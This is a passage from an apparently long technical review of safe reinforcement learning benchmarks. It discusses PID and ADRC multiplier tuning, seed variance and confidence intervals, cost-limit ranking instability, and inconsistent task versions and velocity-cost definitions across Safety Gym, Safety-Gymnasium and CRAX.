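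The cost of 28.3 at K_P = 1 may be a side effect of how CRAX caps the accumulated error at 1. If the cap applies before multiplication by K_I = 0.01, the integral term can add at most 0.01 to λ. The proportional term then has to supply the rest, and it does so only while the cost exceeds its limit. This can't be the whole explanation, because cutting K_I to 0.001 should then have raised the cost too, but it stayed at 25.0.

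The rewards vary more, but much of that variation could be noise. PPO-Lagrangian's base settings earned 56.8 on Reacher Reach in this sweep and 100.2 in CRAX's main comparison, which used ten seeds and the same length of training. That gap is larger than any between the multiplier settings in the table. On Point Push, PID's base settings did worse than all four alternatives, which looks more like an unlucky set of runs than a sign that raising and lowering the gain both help. The sweep is good evidence that the final cost is robust to the multiplier settings on these tasks, but it reveals little about how the gains affect reward.

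### Explaining the disagreement

The two sets of experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | ADRC paper's test of PID | CRAX's test of PID |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 4 million | 500 million |
| Runs per setting | Probably 1 | 3 |
| Cost reported | Average over training | End of training |
| Tasks | CarPush, CarButton | Point Goal, Point Push, Reacher Reach |
| Gains varied | K_D | K_P and K_I |

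Training length and how cost is measured explain part of the gap. If the cost starts at 100, falls steadily to 25 over the first 2 million steps and stays there, the average is about 44 over 4 million steps and about 25 over 500 million. A slow start could therefore explain an average of 35 or 47, but not 121, because only 8 of that run's 4,000 episodes met the limit. Nobody has tested whether that run would have recovered with more training. The final policy is also not always safer than the average over training. On a speed-limited hopping task, PPO with PID had an average cost of 23.92 over training and a cost of 48.20 at the end.

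The tasks probably matter too. CarButton is hard for any multiplier, and PPO-Lagrangian also far exceeded the limit there in OmniSafe's own benchmark. But a hard task alone doesn't make PID sensitive to its settings. Stooke's group found a wide range of usable settings on CarButton1 and two Doggo tasks, though with higher limits and larger networks.

Batch size is a plausible cause because the proportional and derivative terms react directly to the latest cost estimate, which is noisier when batches are small. If episode cost has a standard deviation of 30, as in the earlier examples, the average over a typical OmniSafe batch of 20 episodes has a standard error of 6.7. If CRAX counts batches as Brax does, each update on Point Goal uses about 262,000 steps, equivalent to 262 episodes, and the standard error would be about 1.9. None of these studies varies batch size and gains together, so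 this explanation is untested.

CRAX's results show that a small derivative gain is not enough to make PID fail. CRAX applies its gains to cost per step, so its K_D of 0.01 equals 0.00001 on cost per episode when episodes last 1,000 steps. That is a hundredth of the value in the failed CarPush run, or a tenth after allowing for CRAX's smaller rewards, yet CRAX's costs stayed near 25. A large derivative gain might still cause problems, but CRAX's developers never varied K_D.

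Authors' incentives don't make a result wrong, but they can affect how hard authors tune a baseline and which runs they show. The 2026 paper proposes a replacement for PID, so evidence that PID is fragile strengthens its case. Its authors used OmniSafe's default gains for PID and report no search for better ones. The 2022 study also introduces a rival method, which has no adjustable multiplier. Stooke's group had the opposite incentive, and CRAX's developers have the least at stake because they propose no new algorithm.

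The 2026 paper's tables also contain a mix-up. Numbers that the main text gives for CarPush with TD3 and DDPG (another method that reuses stored experience) reappear in the appendix under CarGoal, with the basic and PID labels swapped. The five-seed PPO numbers for CarPush are the same in both places.

Repeating the CarPush experiment is the least compute-intensive way to settle whether its result holds. A PPO run takes about 10 GPU-hours in that setup, so testing four values of K_D with five seeds each would take about 200 GPU-hours. If most runs with K_D = 0.001 had costs near 35, the apparent sensitivity to K_D would be an effect of the seed.

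### Methods that adapt themselves

The replacement that Zhang and colleagues propose uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Instead of aiming for the limit at once, it follows a target that starts at the current cost and glides down to the limit. It also estimates how strongly noise and policy changes are pushing the cost around, and uses recent costs to set a gain ω automatically. Apart from a correction for the curve of the moving target, the result is a PID rule with

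K_P = a + ωb,  K_I = ωa,  K_D = b + ω

The user no longer sets the three PID gains directly but still has to choose three numbers: a, b and the speed of the glide. The paper's pseudocode also gives the last gain as ω + a, which does not match the derivation. Anyone reimplementing the method would have to guess which version produced the results.

ADRC often kept costs lower during training. With PPO and five seeds, its average cost on CarButton was 34.20 ± 5.75, about half of PID's. The difference was smaller on CarPush, where ADRC averaged 29.16 ± 10.19 and PID 33.74 ± 3.88. A lower cost isn't always an advantage once both methods meet the limit. On a swimming task, the final PPO policies had a reward of 29.39 and a cost of 16.77 with ADRC, compared with 30.10 and 22.44 with PID.

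The paper's own tests don't show that ADRC needs less tuning. Raising the parameter *a* from 0.1 to 1 on CarPush increased the average cost from 13.46 to 48.31, a factor of 3.6. PID's cost differed by a similar factor, 3.5, between its best and worst derivative gains, and ADRC with *a* = 1 did worse than PID with its default settings. As the glide speed rose from 0.05 to 0.25 in equal steps, ADRC's cost went from 24.80 to 13.46, 30.40, 13.45 and 22.09. These swings are probably noise, and noise may also explain some of the variation in PID's results.

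Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the policy's learning rate instead. A larger λ makes the combined objective steeper, so the same learning rate produces a larger step. They demonstrated this with PPO-Lagrangian on a driving task. With λ fixed at 1, a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, and with λ fixed at 5 the order reversed. Their simpler rule is

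learning rate = H₁ / (λ + H₂)

With the team's values, H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 3, the rate is 0.00033 at λ = 0 and 0.000125 at λ = 5. A second version squares the denominator. The rule replaces the fixed learning rate with two parameters, H₁ and H₂, and keeps the three PID gains, which the team left at FSRL's defaults. With the same H₁ and H₂ across four Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, the rule beat all four constant rates on two tasks and roughly matched the best constant rate on the other two.

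To test robustness, the team scaled the constant rate and H₁ by eight factors from 0.2 to 4, with five runs each. The return averaged 514 ± 41 with constant rates and 529 ± 16 with the simpler rule. Most of that gap comes from the smallest constant rate, without which the constant rates average 527. The rule did not make the agent more reliably safe. Constant rates and the squared version each met the cost limit of 10 at five of the eight factors, and the simpler rule met it at four.

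FSRL also divides the policy's loss by 1 + λ by default, which offsets some of the steepening. The adaptive rate could therefore have a different effect in a library that doesn't rescale the loss this way.

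## Repeated runs: how much random seeds change a ranking

Published comparisons in safe reinforcement learning often use three to ten training runs per method, and the 2019 benchmark used three. If a new set of runs would rank the methods differently, the published ranking is little evidence of which algorithms are better.

Repeating a run with new seeds measures only this noise, so it cannot reveal a bug that every run shares or a setting that favours one method. A thousand more runs of PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push in *CRAX* would give a very precise estimate of its low reward, but they would not show that a tighter clip range raises it.

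### Where the randomness enters

Training starts from random network weights. The simulator randomly picks a layout for each episode, and the policy draws each action from a probability distribution. A robot that happens to find a goal early gets useful data sooner, so small chance events can lead to large differences between runs.

A seed fixes these draws, but parallel hardware adds noise that a seed may not control. A graphics processor can add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, and because each addition is rounded, the totals can differ in the last digit. Over millions of steps, these differences are enough to change an action and everything after it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) compared two sets of 100 runs of one Atari-playing algorithm, using the same seeds in both sets. The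 scores of runs with the same seed were only weakly correlated.

Safe reinforcement learning shows signs of the same problem. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the average cost on a drone task as a fraction of the limit. The average is 0.23 with three seeds and 0.02 with six, including the original three. Costs on this task can't be negative, so adding three runs could at most halve the average, to about 0.12. Either the original seeds gave different results the second time or the table contains an error.

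In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) added image-based signals to PPO-Lagrangian and tested it on simulated driving. On the hardest setting, the catastrophe rate (the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost) fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, an improvement of 12.2 percentage points over ten seeds. They also trained a second set of agents with the same effective configuration. On the four seeds that both sets shared, the catastrophe rates differed by 11.5 points. The 95% interval for the improvement, 3.2 to 21.8 points, excludes zero, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

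Evaluating a trained policy adds more noise. In another of their experiments, the same three policies had an average cost of 35.99 in one evaluation and 40.89 in a repeat.

### What an interval over seeds means

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for a method's true average, the one that unlimited runs would produce. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. The usual formula for n runs is

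interval = mean ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation between runs. The factor t allows for the fact that s is itself an estimate, and it is very large when n is small:

| Runs | t | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 × s |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 × s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 × s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 × s |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 × s |

Three runs with returns of 20, 22 and 24 have a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 2, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 17 to 27. A competing method with an average of 25 could easily be no better.

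The confidence interval describes only the average across runs. With ten runs and the same standard deviation of 2, the average is known to within about 1.4, but an eleventh run could plausibly land 4.7 away from it. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends reporting tolerance intervals alongside confidence intervals. A tolerance interval covers a stated share of individual runs, so it is more useful to someone who will train one robot and use it.

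### CRAX's seed study

CRAX's developers trained eight methods with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of all eight tasks, for 500 million steps per run. They divided the half-width of each 95% interval by the mean to compare tasks with different scales, and averaged the ratios over the methods and over reward and cost. The average half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

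Averaging one more run reduces 1/√n by only 18%, so most of the drop from 90% to 40% probably comes from the factor t.

The developers conclude that running more than five seeds adds little on most tasks. This holds when the differences between methods are large. But on Point Goal, FOCOPS leads PPO-Lagrangian by only 8% in reward, and an interval of ±22% would be too wide to distinguish them.

The half-width also varies by task. With ten seeds, it is about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle, but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks, it stays near 30% even with 20 seeds because some runs never learn a useful policy. A small average reward also makes the percentage larger. FOCOPS earns an average reward of 0.4 on Spider Lift, so a half-width of 0.4 would count as 100%.

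Intervals this wide undermine some of the wins in CRAX's ranking. On the easiest level of Walker Pathway, P3O ranks first with a reward of 9,137, followed by the Sauté version of PPO with 9,095 and PPO-Lagrangian with 8,974. All three are within the cost limit. A half-width of 30% would be about 2,700, so the 42-point gap between first and second place is almost no evidence that P3O is better.

On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Suppose each run has a 75% chance of scoring about 100 and a 25% chance of failing and scoring 10, for a true average of 77.5. The chance that three runs all succeed is 0.75³, or 42%. Their scores might then be 98, 100 and 102, which gives a 95% interval of 95 to 105. An interval that should miss the true average 5% of the time would therefore miss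 it at least 42% of the time. With 20 runs, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.3%.

CRAX's hyperparameter sweeps included both tasks and used three seeds per setting, so small differences in reward between settings may be due to chance.

### Three seeds and ten seeds in the same benchmark

CRAX reports results for five methods at their base settings after 500 million steps, once with three seeds in the sweep of safety-specific settings and once with ten in the main comparison. Each cell gives the reward with three seeds, then with ten.

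| Method | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.5 / 34.3 | 32.1 / 26.6 | 56.8 / 100.2 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 34.6 / 34.0 | 20.8 / 17.2 | 67.9 / 89.4 |
| Sauté version of PPO | 34.6 / 33.9 | 16.6 / 41.7 | 24.8 / 176.6 |
| P3O | 34.5 / 33.6 | 47.9 / 47.7 | 31.4 / 98.6 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 / 37.2 | 52.8 / 64.3 | 120.7 / 149.4 |

The three-seed and ten-seed results agree closely on Point Goal, as its narrow intervals would suggest. On Reacher Reach, PPO-Lagrangian earns 76% more with ten seeds than with three, and the Sauté version moves from last of the five to first.

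Seeds may explain this, since results from a few runs can be misleading on Reacher Reach. But all five methods score lower on that task with three seeds than with ten. If each method were equally likely to score higher or lower, all five would score lower about 3% of the time. The true chance could be higher if the methods shared seeds or if a few very good runs pull up the ten-seed averages.

The Sauté result is harder to explain by chance. If its three runs were among the ten, the other seven would have to average a reward of 242, well above unconstrained PPO's average of 206. On Point Push, its cost was 48.4 with three seeds and 244.3 with ten. The published averages don't rule out an unreported difference in code or settings as the cause of these gaps.

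### How a cost limit turns noise into rank

A small error in reward usually changes a ranking only when two methods have similar rewards, but a small error in cost can disqualify the top-ranked method. On the easiest level of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian beat FOCOPS despite a lower reward (34.3 against 37.2) because its cost of 24.9 was within the limit and FOCOPS's cost of 25.1 was not. In the two three-seed sweeps, FOCOPS had costs of 25.0 and 24.8 at the same base settings, so it could pass in one experiment and fail in the next.

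Close calls like this are common because many methods aim for a cost at the limit. Five of the seven safe RL methods on this task have costs between 24.8 and 25.2. Suppose all five have a true average cost of exactly 25, which is the limit, and the noise is symmetric. Each then has an even chance of counting as safe, and the winner is the one that counts as safe and has the highest reward. FOCOPS, which has the highest reward of the five, would win half of all repeated experiments, PPO-Lagrangian a quarter, and PPO with a PID multiplier an eighth.

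Running more seeds would not fix this, because when a policy's true average cost is 25, the measured average would still fall above 25 as often as below it, though by smaller amounts. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that researchers can only estimate a policy's expected cost from a finite number of episodes.

A rule based on intervals is more stable, but it has to specify whether a method passes when its interval includes the limit. If a half-width of 5% applies to cost on Point Goal, each average is uncertain by about 1.25. A lenient rule would disqualify a method only when its whole interval lies above the limit, and FOCOPS would then win. But under this rule, a study with fewer runs would find fewer violations because its intervals are wider. A strict rule would require the whole interval to lie below the limit, so an average cost would have to be under 23.75.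 Only PPO with cost subtracted from reward would pass, with a reward of 27.1 and a cost of 10.2.

The strict rule suits a safety requirement better if experimenters know about it in advance. They could then train every method with a limit of, say, 23 and test it against 25.

### Average costs that hide unsafe runs

The constraint in a CMDP applies to a single policy, and each seed produces a different one. Averaging cost over seeds shows only whether these policies meet the limit on average, so a very safe run can offset an unsafe one.

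In one of Tetteh and Fleming's tables, five runs of their method on a racing task had costs of 26.95, 53.30, 26.25, 9.90 and 8.30. The mean of 24.94 is just within the limit of 25, but three of the five policies exceed it. In the same table, CPO's mean of 17.60 comes from two runs with costs of 35.10 and 0.10. None of the agents finished any stage of the course, so a low cost mostly means that the car barely moved.

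The number of safe runs also depends on how one measures safety. Two of the five policies met the cost limit over 20 test episodes per run, and three met it over 50. Four met it by the average cost at the end of training, when the agents still sampled their actions from the policy's distribution.

A large standard deviation can be the same warning sign when a paper prints only averages. With three seeds, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a cost of 0.68 ± 1.18 on another drone task, against a limit of 1, and marks the agent as safe. If the second number is the standard deviation between runs, two runs must have had almost no cost and the third about twice the limit.

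### Better reporting and its price

The simplest improvement is to report the average cost together with the share of runs that stay within the limit. This share is also uncertain. If only 60% of a method's runs are safe, three runs will all be safe 22% of the time. Even if ten out of ten runs are safe, the true share could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains each method with ten seeds and tests each resulting policy on 1,000 episodes. It reports intervals, the share of safe episodes, the largest violation and the safety rate of the worst seed. The worst seed's safety rate shows whether a good average hides a bad policy.

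Agarwal and colleagues offer several tools for experiments with few runs, including a stratified bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap estimates an interval by resampling the existing runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average thousands of times. With three runs, the interval tends to be too narrow because no resampled average can fall outside the range of the three scores. In their Atari data, intervals for a single task needed at least 20 to 30 runs to be reliable. The stratified version resamples within each task and then combines the tasks, which gives an interval for the whole benchmark rather than for any one task. It worked with about five to ten runs per task.

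"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. This suits rewards but is dangerous for costs, because it can hide unsafe runs. If six runs have a cost of 20 and two have a cost of 80, the ordinary mean is 35, which exceeds a limit of 25. The interquartile mean is 20, which is within the limit, because both unsafe runs are dropped.

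A performance profile avoids this problem by showing the whole distribution. For cost, it would plot the share of runs at or below each value, so the curve's height at a cost of 25 would be the share of runs within the limit.

The probability of improvement is how often a run of one method beats a run of another, counted over all possible pairings. Tetteh and Fleming trained their method three times with one component and three times without it. The final costs were 23.15, 44.21 and 24.12 with the component and 53.89, 23.37 and 43.23 without it. The version with the component had the lower cost in six of the nine pairings, or 67%. Its average cost was also lower, 30.5 against 40.2, but in their permutation test, a random regrouping of the six runs gives at least as large a gap 30% of the time. With three runs on each side, this percentage cannot fall below 5%, even if every run of one method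 beats every run of the other.

The number of seeds needed depends on the difference that researchers want to detect, as Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain. A common approximation for an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ is

runs per method ≈ 16 × (s / Δ)²

With a standard deviation of 2, detecting a difference of 2 takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a difference of 0.5 takes about 256. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, likewise argues that reliably finding the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds per algorithm and task.

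*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* advises using the same seeds for both methods and comparing the runs in pairs, which can reduce the number of runs needed. This helps only if a seed affects both methods in similar ways. The weak correlation between identically seeded runs in Agarwal's experiment suggests that the reduction may sometimes be small.

Running more seeds can take a lot of compute. Agarwal's case study took 18,200 runs and roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time. Faster simulators reduce this considerably. CRAX's full evaluation took two weeks on one GPU, and its developers estimate that an equivalent evaluation in Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year.

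Extra runs help most on the hardest tasks. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so narrowing an interval from ±30% at ten seeds to ±10% takes about 90 seeds. For eight methods on one task, that is 720 runs. At 13 minutes per run, which is what CRAX's PPO needs on Reacher Reach, they would take about six and a half days on one GPU.

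## The same task in different versions and simulators

More seeds make a score more certain, but only for the exact task the agents trained on. A benchmark task is a program that combines a robot model, a physics engine, a rule for placing obstacles, and formulas for reward and cost. Developers can change any of these without renaming the task.

Papers also shorten task names, so "PointGoal1" can mean either Safexp-PointGoal1-v0 in OpenAI's Safety Gym or SafetyPointGoal1-v0 in Safety-Gymnasium. The suffix v0 doesn't distinguish them, because each library has its own version numbering.

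### PointGoal1 in three benchmarks

The table compares these two versions with the closest task in CRAX. "Not established" marks details that the benchmarks' papers, documentation and release notes do not make clear.

| | Safety Gym | Safety-Gymnasium | CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | Safexp-PointGoal1-v0 | SafetyPointGoal1-v0 | Point Goal, Level 1 |
| Physics engine | MuJoCo through mujoco-py 2.0.2.7 | MuJoCo 2.3.0 or later, called directly | MJX, a version of MuJoCo for GPUs |
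| Robot | Turns, and drives forwards or backwards | Same robot with adjusted parameters | "Holonomic sphere" |
| Observations | Motion sensors and lidar; number of readings not established | Motion sensors and three lidar rings of 16 readings | 62 numbers, including lidar and compass |
| Hazards | Number not established | 8 | 12 |
| Vases | 1, no penalty | 1, no penalty | None listed |
| Layout | New in every episode | New in every episode | Not established |
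| Reward | Progress plus goal bonus, both weighted 1 by default | Progress plus goal bonus; weights not established | Progress plus goal bonus; weights not established |
| Hazard cost per step | 0 or 1 | Formula grows with depth; conversion to 0 or 1 not established | Grows with depth |
| Where the program finds the cost | In a dictionary of extra information | In a separate field | Not established |

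The new physics engine may have little effect, because the robot drives through hazards without touching anything. The change to the robot could matter more, because a robot that oscillates less might reach more goals with the same algorithm. Training the same PPO program on both versions would measure the combined effect of the changes.

The cost formula could have a large effect on how many steps in a hazard a cost limit allows. In *CRAX*, a robot inside a hazard of radius r, at distance d from its centre, incurs a cost proportional to 1 − d/r. With a weight of 1, this averages 0.5 per step if the robot drives straight through the centre at a steady speed. Ten such steps would cost 5, compared with 10 in Safety Gym, so a limit of 25 would allow twice as many.

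The last row of the table affects old code but not the task itself. Ray and colleagues put the cost in a dictionary returned with each step, while Safety-Gymnasium's page on PyPI, the Python package index, shows a step function that returns cost as one of six separate values. Running a 2019 program on the newer task therefore requires a converter, which can introduce mistakes. Safety-Gymnasium's own developers made a mistake of this kind, and version 0.1.1 fixed an episode-restarting component that had left out the cost, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*.

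The same release fixed a bug in the compass readings. PointGoal1 uses lidar to locate the goal, so it was probably unaffected. The release notes mention a new task suffix only for the velocity tasks, so a task's full name doesn't record every fix. Readers also need the package version to know which fixes a task includes.

CRAX's developers deliberately made their navigation tasks harder, with denser hazards and a walled arena, because training is so fast on their simulator. They state that scores are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium results. PPO-Lagrangian scores 34.3 on their Point Goal and 12.96 on PointGoal1 in OmniSafe's table, with a cost near 25 in both. This 2.6-fold difference does not measure how much better one program is than the other, because the tasks differ and CRAX trained for 50 times as many steps.

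### Changes made by individual papers

Researchers also modify tasks for their own experiments. *SPiDR* (2025), which concerns moving policies from simulation to real robots, uses a version of PointGoal2 rewritten for MJX. According to the paper, the positions of the robot, goal and obstacles are randomised at the beginning of training, whereas Safety Gym randomises them in every episode. The difference may only be loose wording, but a reader would need the code to check. The evaluation also varies the robot's mass, joint damping and motor gearing, so its scores partly measure how well a policy performs on a robot that differs from the one used in training.

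*SafeDreamer* (2023) uses the name SafetyPointGoal1 for a task with rearranged cameras and a modified state representation, meant to make the environment easier for the agent to model. The modified representation comes from three earlier papers. All experiments in *SafeDreamer* use the same settings, so comparisons within the paper are fair, but its scores should not be compared with results from the standard observations.

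Another project keeps an old Safety Gym task name, Safexp-PointButton1-v0, but replaces the environment code. According to its README, mirrored on the code site uithub, it uses the environment from CVPO, a 2022 method, to speed up training. The README refers readers to an appendix of the CVPO paper for a description of the environment. Someone who relied on the task name alone would download OpenAI's original and train on a different environment from the one the project used.

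### Two definitions of speeding

According to a copy of Safety-Gymnasium's README on Ecosyste.ms, the velocity tasks were widely used but at first had no official library, and researchers built the costs from extra information the simulator provides. The FOCOPS code on GitHub, for example, runs the ordinary walking task Humanoid-v3 with a separate setting that adds a velocity constraint, and the constrained task has no name of its own.

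In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, the cost at each step is the robot's speed:

c_t = √(v_x² + v_y²), or |v_x| for robots that move along a line

The limit applies to the discounted total, Σ 0.99ᵗ c_t. For a robot that moves at a steady speed v for 1,000 steps, this total is almost exactly 100v. The ant's limit of 103.12 therefore corresponds to an average speed of about 1.03 metres per second.

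The published return confirms that the total speed of 103 is discounted. FOCOPS's ant earned 1,830 in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. The documentation for Gym, the library that supplied the original ant, gives a reward of 1 for each step the ant survives, so at least 830 must have come from moving forwards. An undiscounted total of 103 could not have produced that much reward.

Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page defines the cost differently:

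c_t = 1 if the speed is above a threshold, otherwise 0

Experimenters usually compare the plain total with a limit of 25, so the robot may exceed the speed limit by any amount in up to 25 steps per episode.

The same behaviour can be within the cost limit under one definition and over it under the other. An ant that walks steadily at 2 metres per second has a FOCOPS cost of about 200, nearly twice the limit, but its Safety-Gymnasium cost is 0 because its speed is below the threshold of 2.62 metres per second. Another ant might walk at 0.9 metres per second and sprint at 3 metres per second for 30 steps spread through the episode. Its average speed is 0.963 metres per second, so its FOCOPS cost is about 96, which is within the limit, but its Safety-Gymnasium cost is 30, which is over the limit.

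Returns aren't comparable either. Under FOCOPS's limit, an ant moving at a steady speed can earn at most about 2,030, with 1,000 for surviving and 1,030 for moving. At Safety-Gymnasium's threshold, the maximum is about 3,620. An ant at a steady speed couldn't reach 3,000 under the older limit, so a new method's return of 3,000 on the newer task wouldn't show that it beats FOCOPS, even though it is 64% higher than FOCOPS's 1,830.

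Safety-Gymnasium counts only the Swimmer's forward speed, because the robot moves by wriggling from side to side. FOCOPS's rule for robots that move in a plane also counts its sideways speed. FOCOPS's Swimmer had a cost of 25.29, or an average speed of about 0.25, but its return of 31.94 implies a net forward speed of only about 0.03. It apparently used most of its speed allowance on movement that earned no reward.

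The Safety-Gymnasium paper defines the velocity cost as the length of the velocity vector, as FOCOPS does, but the online documentation gives the 0-or-1 rule. The published scores fit the documentation. Unconstrained PPO's highest cost on the six tasks is about 960 per episode, which is plausible as a count of up to 1,000 steps. If cost were speed itself, a limit of 25 on the plain total would hold robots to an average of 0.025 metres per second, so they would barely move.

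### How the speed limits were set

Both groups based their speed limits on half of what unconstrained PPO reached after a million training steps, but the limits are very different. The FOCOPS column converts each limit into the steady speed that would just meet it. All values are in metres per second.

| Robot | FOCOPS | Safety-Gymnasium v0 | Safety-Gymnasium v1 | Change from v0 to v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
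| Ant | 1.03 | 2.57 | 2.62 | +2% |
| HalfCheetah | 1.52 | 2.88 | 3.21 | +11% |
| Hopper | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.74 | +98% |
| Humanoid | 0.20 | 2.35 | 1.41 | −40% |
| Swimmer | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.23 | +371% |
| Walker2d | 0.82 | 1.71 | 2.34 | +37% |

Part of the difference arises because FOCOPS's limit is half of PPO's total cost, and so reflects average speed, while Safety-Gymnasium used PPO's maximum speed. The limit also depends on which PPO implementation is used to set it. In OmniSafe's comparison, Tianshou's PPO earned 80% more reward than OmniSafe's on HalfCheetah, where nearly all the reward comes from speed. A limit set from Tianshou's agent could therefore be about 80% higher. The code-level details of one PPO implementation thus become part of the task and affect the results of every method later tested on it.

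Safety-Gymnasium's developers changed the thresholds when they moved the velocity tasks to v1 in package version 0.2.0. The release note gives no reason. Results for the ant should be close in v0 and v1 because its threshold rose by only 2%. For other robots, the same behaviour can count as safe in one version and unsafe in the other. A swimmer moving at a steady 0.15 metres per second has a cost of 1,000 in v0 and 0 in v1, while the cost for a humanoid moving at a steady 2 metres per second rises from 0 to 1,000.

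The documentation makes this easy to miss because it lists the old thresholds under the heading "v0", but every task in that list has a name ending in v1. Someone who searched the page for SafetySwimmerVelocity-v1 would find both 0.2282 and 0.04845.

FOCOPS used version 3 of Gym's walking robots, while Safety-Gymnasium builds on version 4. In version 4, the ant's observations leave out contact forces by default. Earlier versions could include them, but according to Gym's documentation, the readings were reportedly always zero with mujoco-py above version 2.0. The FOCOPS instructions specify mujoco-py 1.50.1.0 or later, which allows versions both with and without this problem, so two people could follow the instructions correctly and train ants that receive different observations.

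### Circle tasks across simulators

Circle tasks have the same problem across more simulators. Achiam and colleagues built the original Ant-Circle in the rllab toolkit for the 2017 CPO paper. The FOCOPS team copied its geometry, with a circle of radius 10 and a safe zone that extends 3 units to either side, but rebuilt it in Gym and raised the cost limit to 50. Bullet-Safety-Gym has another version that runs on the PyBullet simulator.

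*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) collects recorded experience from Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium for agents that learn without further trial and error. Each suite has a Circle task for a car. The paper describes Bullet-Safety-Gym as similar to Safety-Gymnasium but with shorter episodes and more kinds of robot. Shorter episodes leave less time to accumulate reward or cost, so raw totals from the two car tasks have different scales.

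Liu's group divides each cost by its limit and rescales each return between the lowest and highest returns observed for that task. This makes the scores look more comparable than they are. If the lowest return is 0 in two versions of a task, and the highest is 30 in one and 40 in the other, a return of 20 becomes 0.67 in the first and 0.50 in the second. Rescaled scores from a short PyBullet task and a long MuJoCo one fall in the same range, but the tasks still aren't equivalent.

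### CRAX's replication of the ant task

CRAX's developers ran the most direct test of whether a task behaves the same way in two simulators. They chose SafetyAntVelocity-v1 because it is little more than a standard robot and a speed threshold, which makes it easier to match across simulators than a navigation task.

They trained PPO-Lagrangian in Safety-Gymnasium with OmniSafe's default program and in CRAX with their own program, using ten seeds and 2 million steps in each. Both used a speed threshold of 2.62 and a cost limit of 25. They also switched off CRAX's usual reward scaling and shortened its episodes from 2,000 steps to 1,000.

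Because of the last adjustment, even CRAX's standard velocity scores aren't comparable with Safety-Gymnasium's. Over 2,000 steps instead of 1,000, the same walking speed earns twice the reward, and a limit of 25 allows speeding in 1.25% of steps instead of 2.5%. CRAX's labels can also mislead. They give the easiest level's speed limit as 1.0 times a baseline, but the limits match Safety-Gymnasium's thresholds, which are half of PPO's maximum speed.

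| | Safety-Gymnasium with OmniSafe | CRAX |
|---|---|---|
| Return before training | About −175 | About −10 |
| Steps until the return levels off | About 1.9 million | About 1.0 million |
| Final return | About 3,000 | About 3,000 |
| Final cost | Oscillates around 25 | Oscillates around 25 |
| Overshoot of the cost limit | Larger | Smaller |

The gap at the start comes from the ant's penalty for large actions, which is normally half the sum of their squares. OmniSafe computes this penalty from the raw actions, while CRAX uses the squashed ones. If the untrained policy samples a 2 for each of the ant's eight joints, the penalty is 0.5 × 8 × 2² = 16 in OmniSafe. CRAX first squashes each 2 to about 0.96, so its penalty is only about 3.7, even though the two ants move almost identically.

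The matching final returns are weaker evidence than they seem, because the speed limit holds a steady walker's return to about 3,620, before any penalty for large actions. Two competent programs would probably finish close together even if the simulators differed somewhat. The matching costs are also weak evidence, because a Lagrange multiplier pushes the cost towards 25 in any simulator.

Learning speed is more informative, and it differs by almost a factor of two between the two setups. Comparing the agents after 1 million steps would show a clear winner, but by 2 million they would be tied. The experiment doesn't identify the cause. MJX and ordinary MuJoCo calculate contacts differently, which could matter for a robot that walks on four feet, but the two PPO programs also differ. Running a single PPO program in both simulators would separate these explanations. CRAX's developers call the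 comparison a sanity check and don't claim that the tasks are equivalent step for step.

### Copied and rerun baselines

Researchers who propose a new method need scores for older methods, which they can either copy from published papers or get by running the older methods again. Copying saves a lot of computing time, but the comparison is valid only if the task is the same.

It can be hard to tell which option a paper chose. *OmniSafe* compares its unconstrained algorithms with Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3 in a table that refers to "published baselines", but the accompanying text describes a comparison with open-source implementations. The developers may have run those programs on Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks or taken scores from elsewhere. If they copied scores for Gym's ordinary walking tasks, the speed cost would not affect the comparison, since these algorithms ignore it, but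 changes to the robots between versions 3 and 4 still could. The identical PPO costs in the SafePO and OmniSafe tables also suggest reuse, but this is less worrying because both libraries use Safety-Gymnasium.

Other projects avoid the problem by running all the baselines themselves. The project that borrowed CVPO's environment evaluated all its baselines in it. The FOCOPS team also trained every competing method on its own tasks, using its own version of CPO based on Achiam's code. This was necessary because no earlier score existed for its exact combination of speed cost and limit.

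Rerunning the baselines ensures that every method faces the same task, but researchers then choose the code and settings for their own method's competitors and may tune them badly. Copying published scores carries a different risk, because the scores may come from the wrong task. Researchers can guard against both problems by first checking that their copy of an older program reproduces a published score on the original task version, and then rerunning the baselines.

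### What identifies a task

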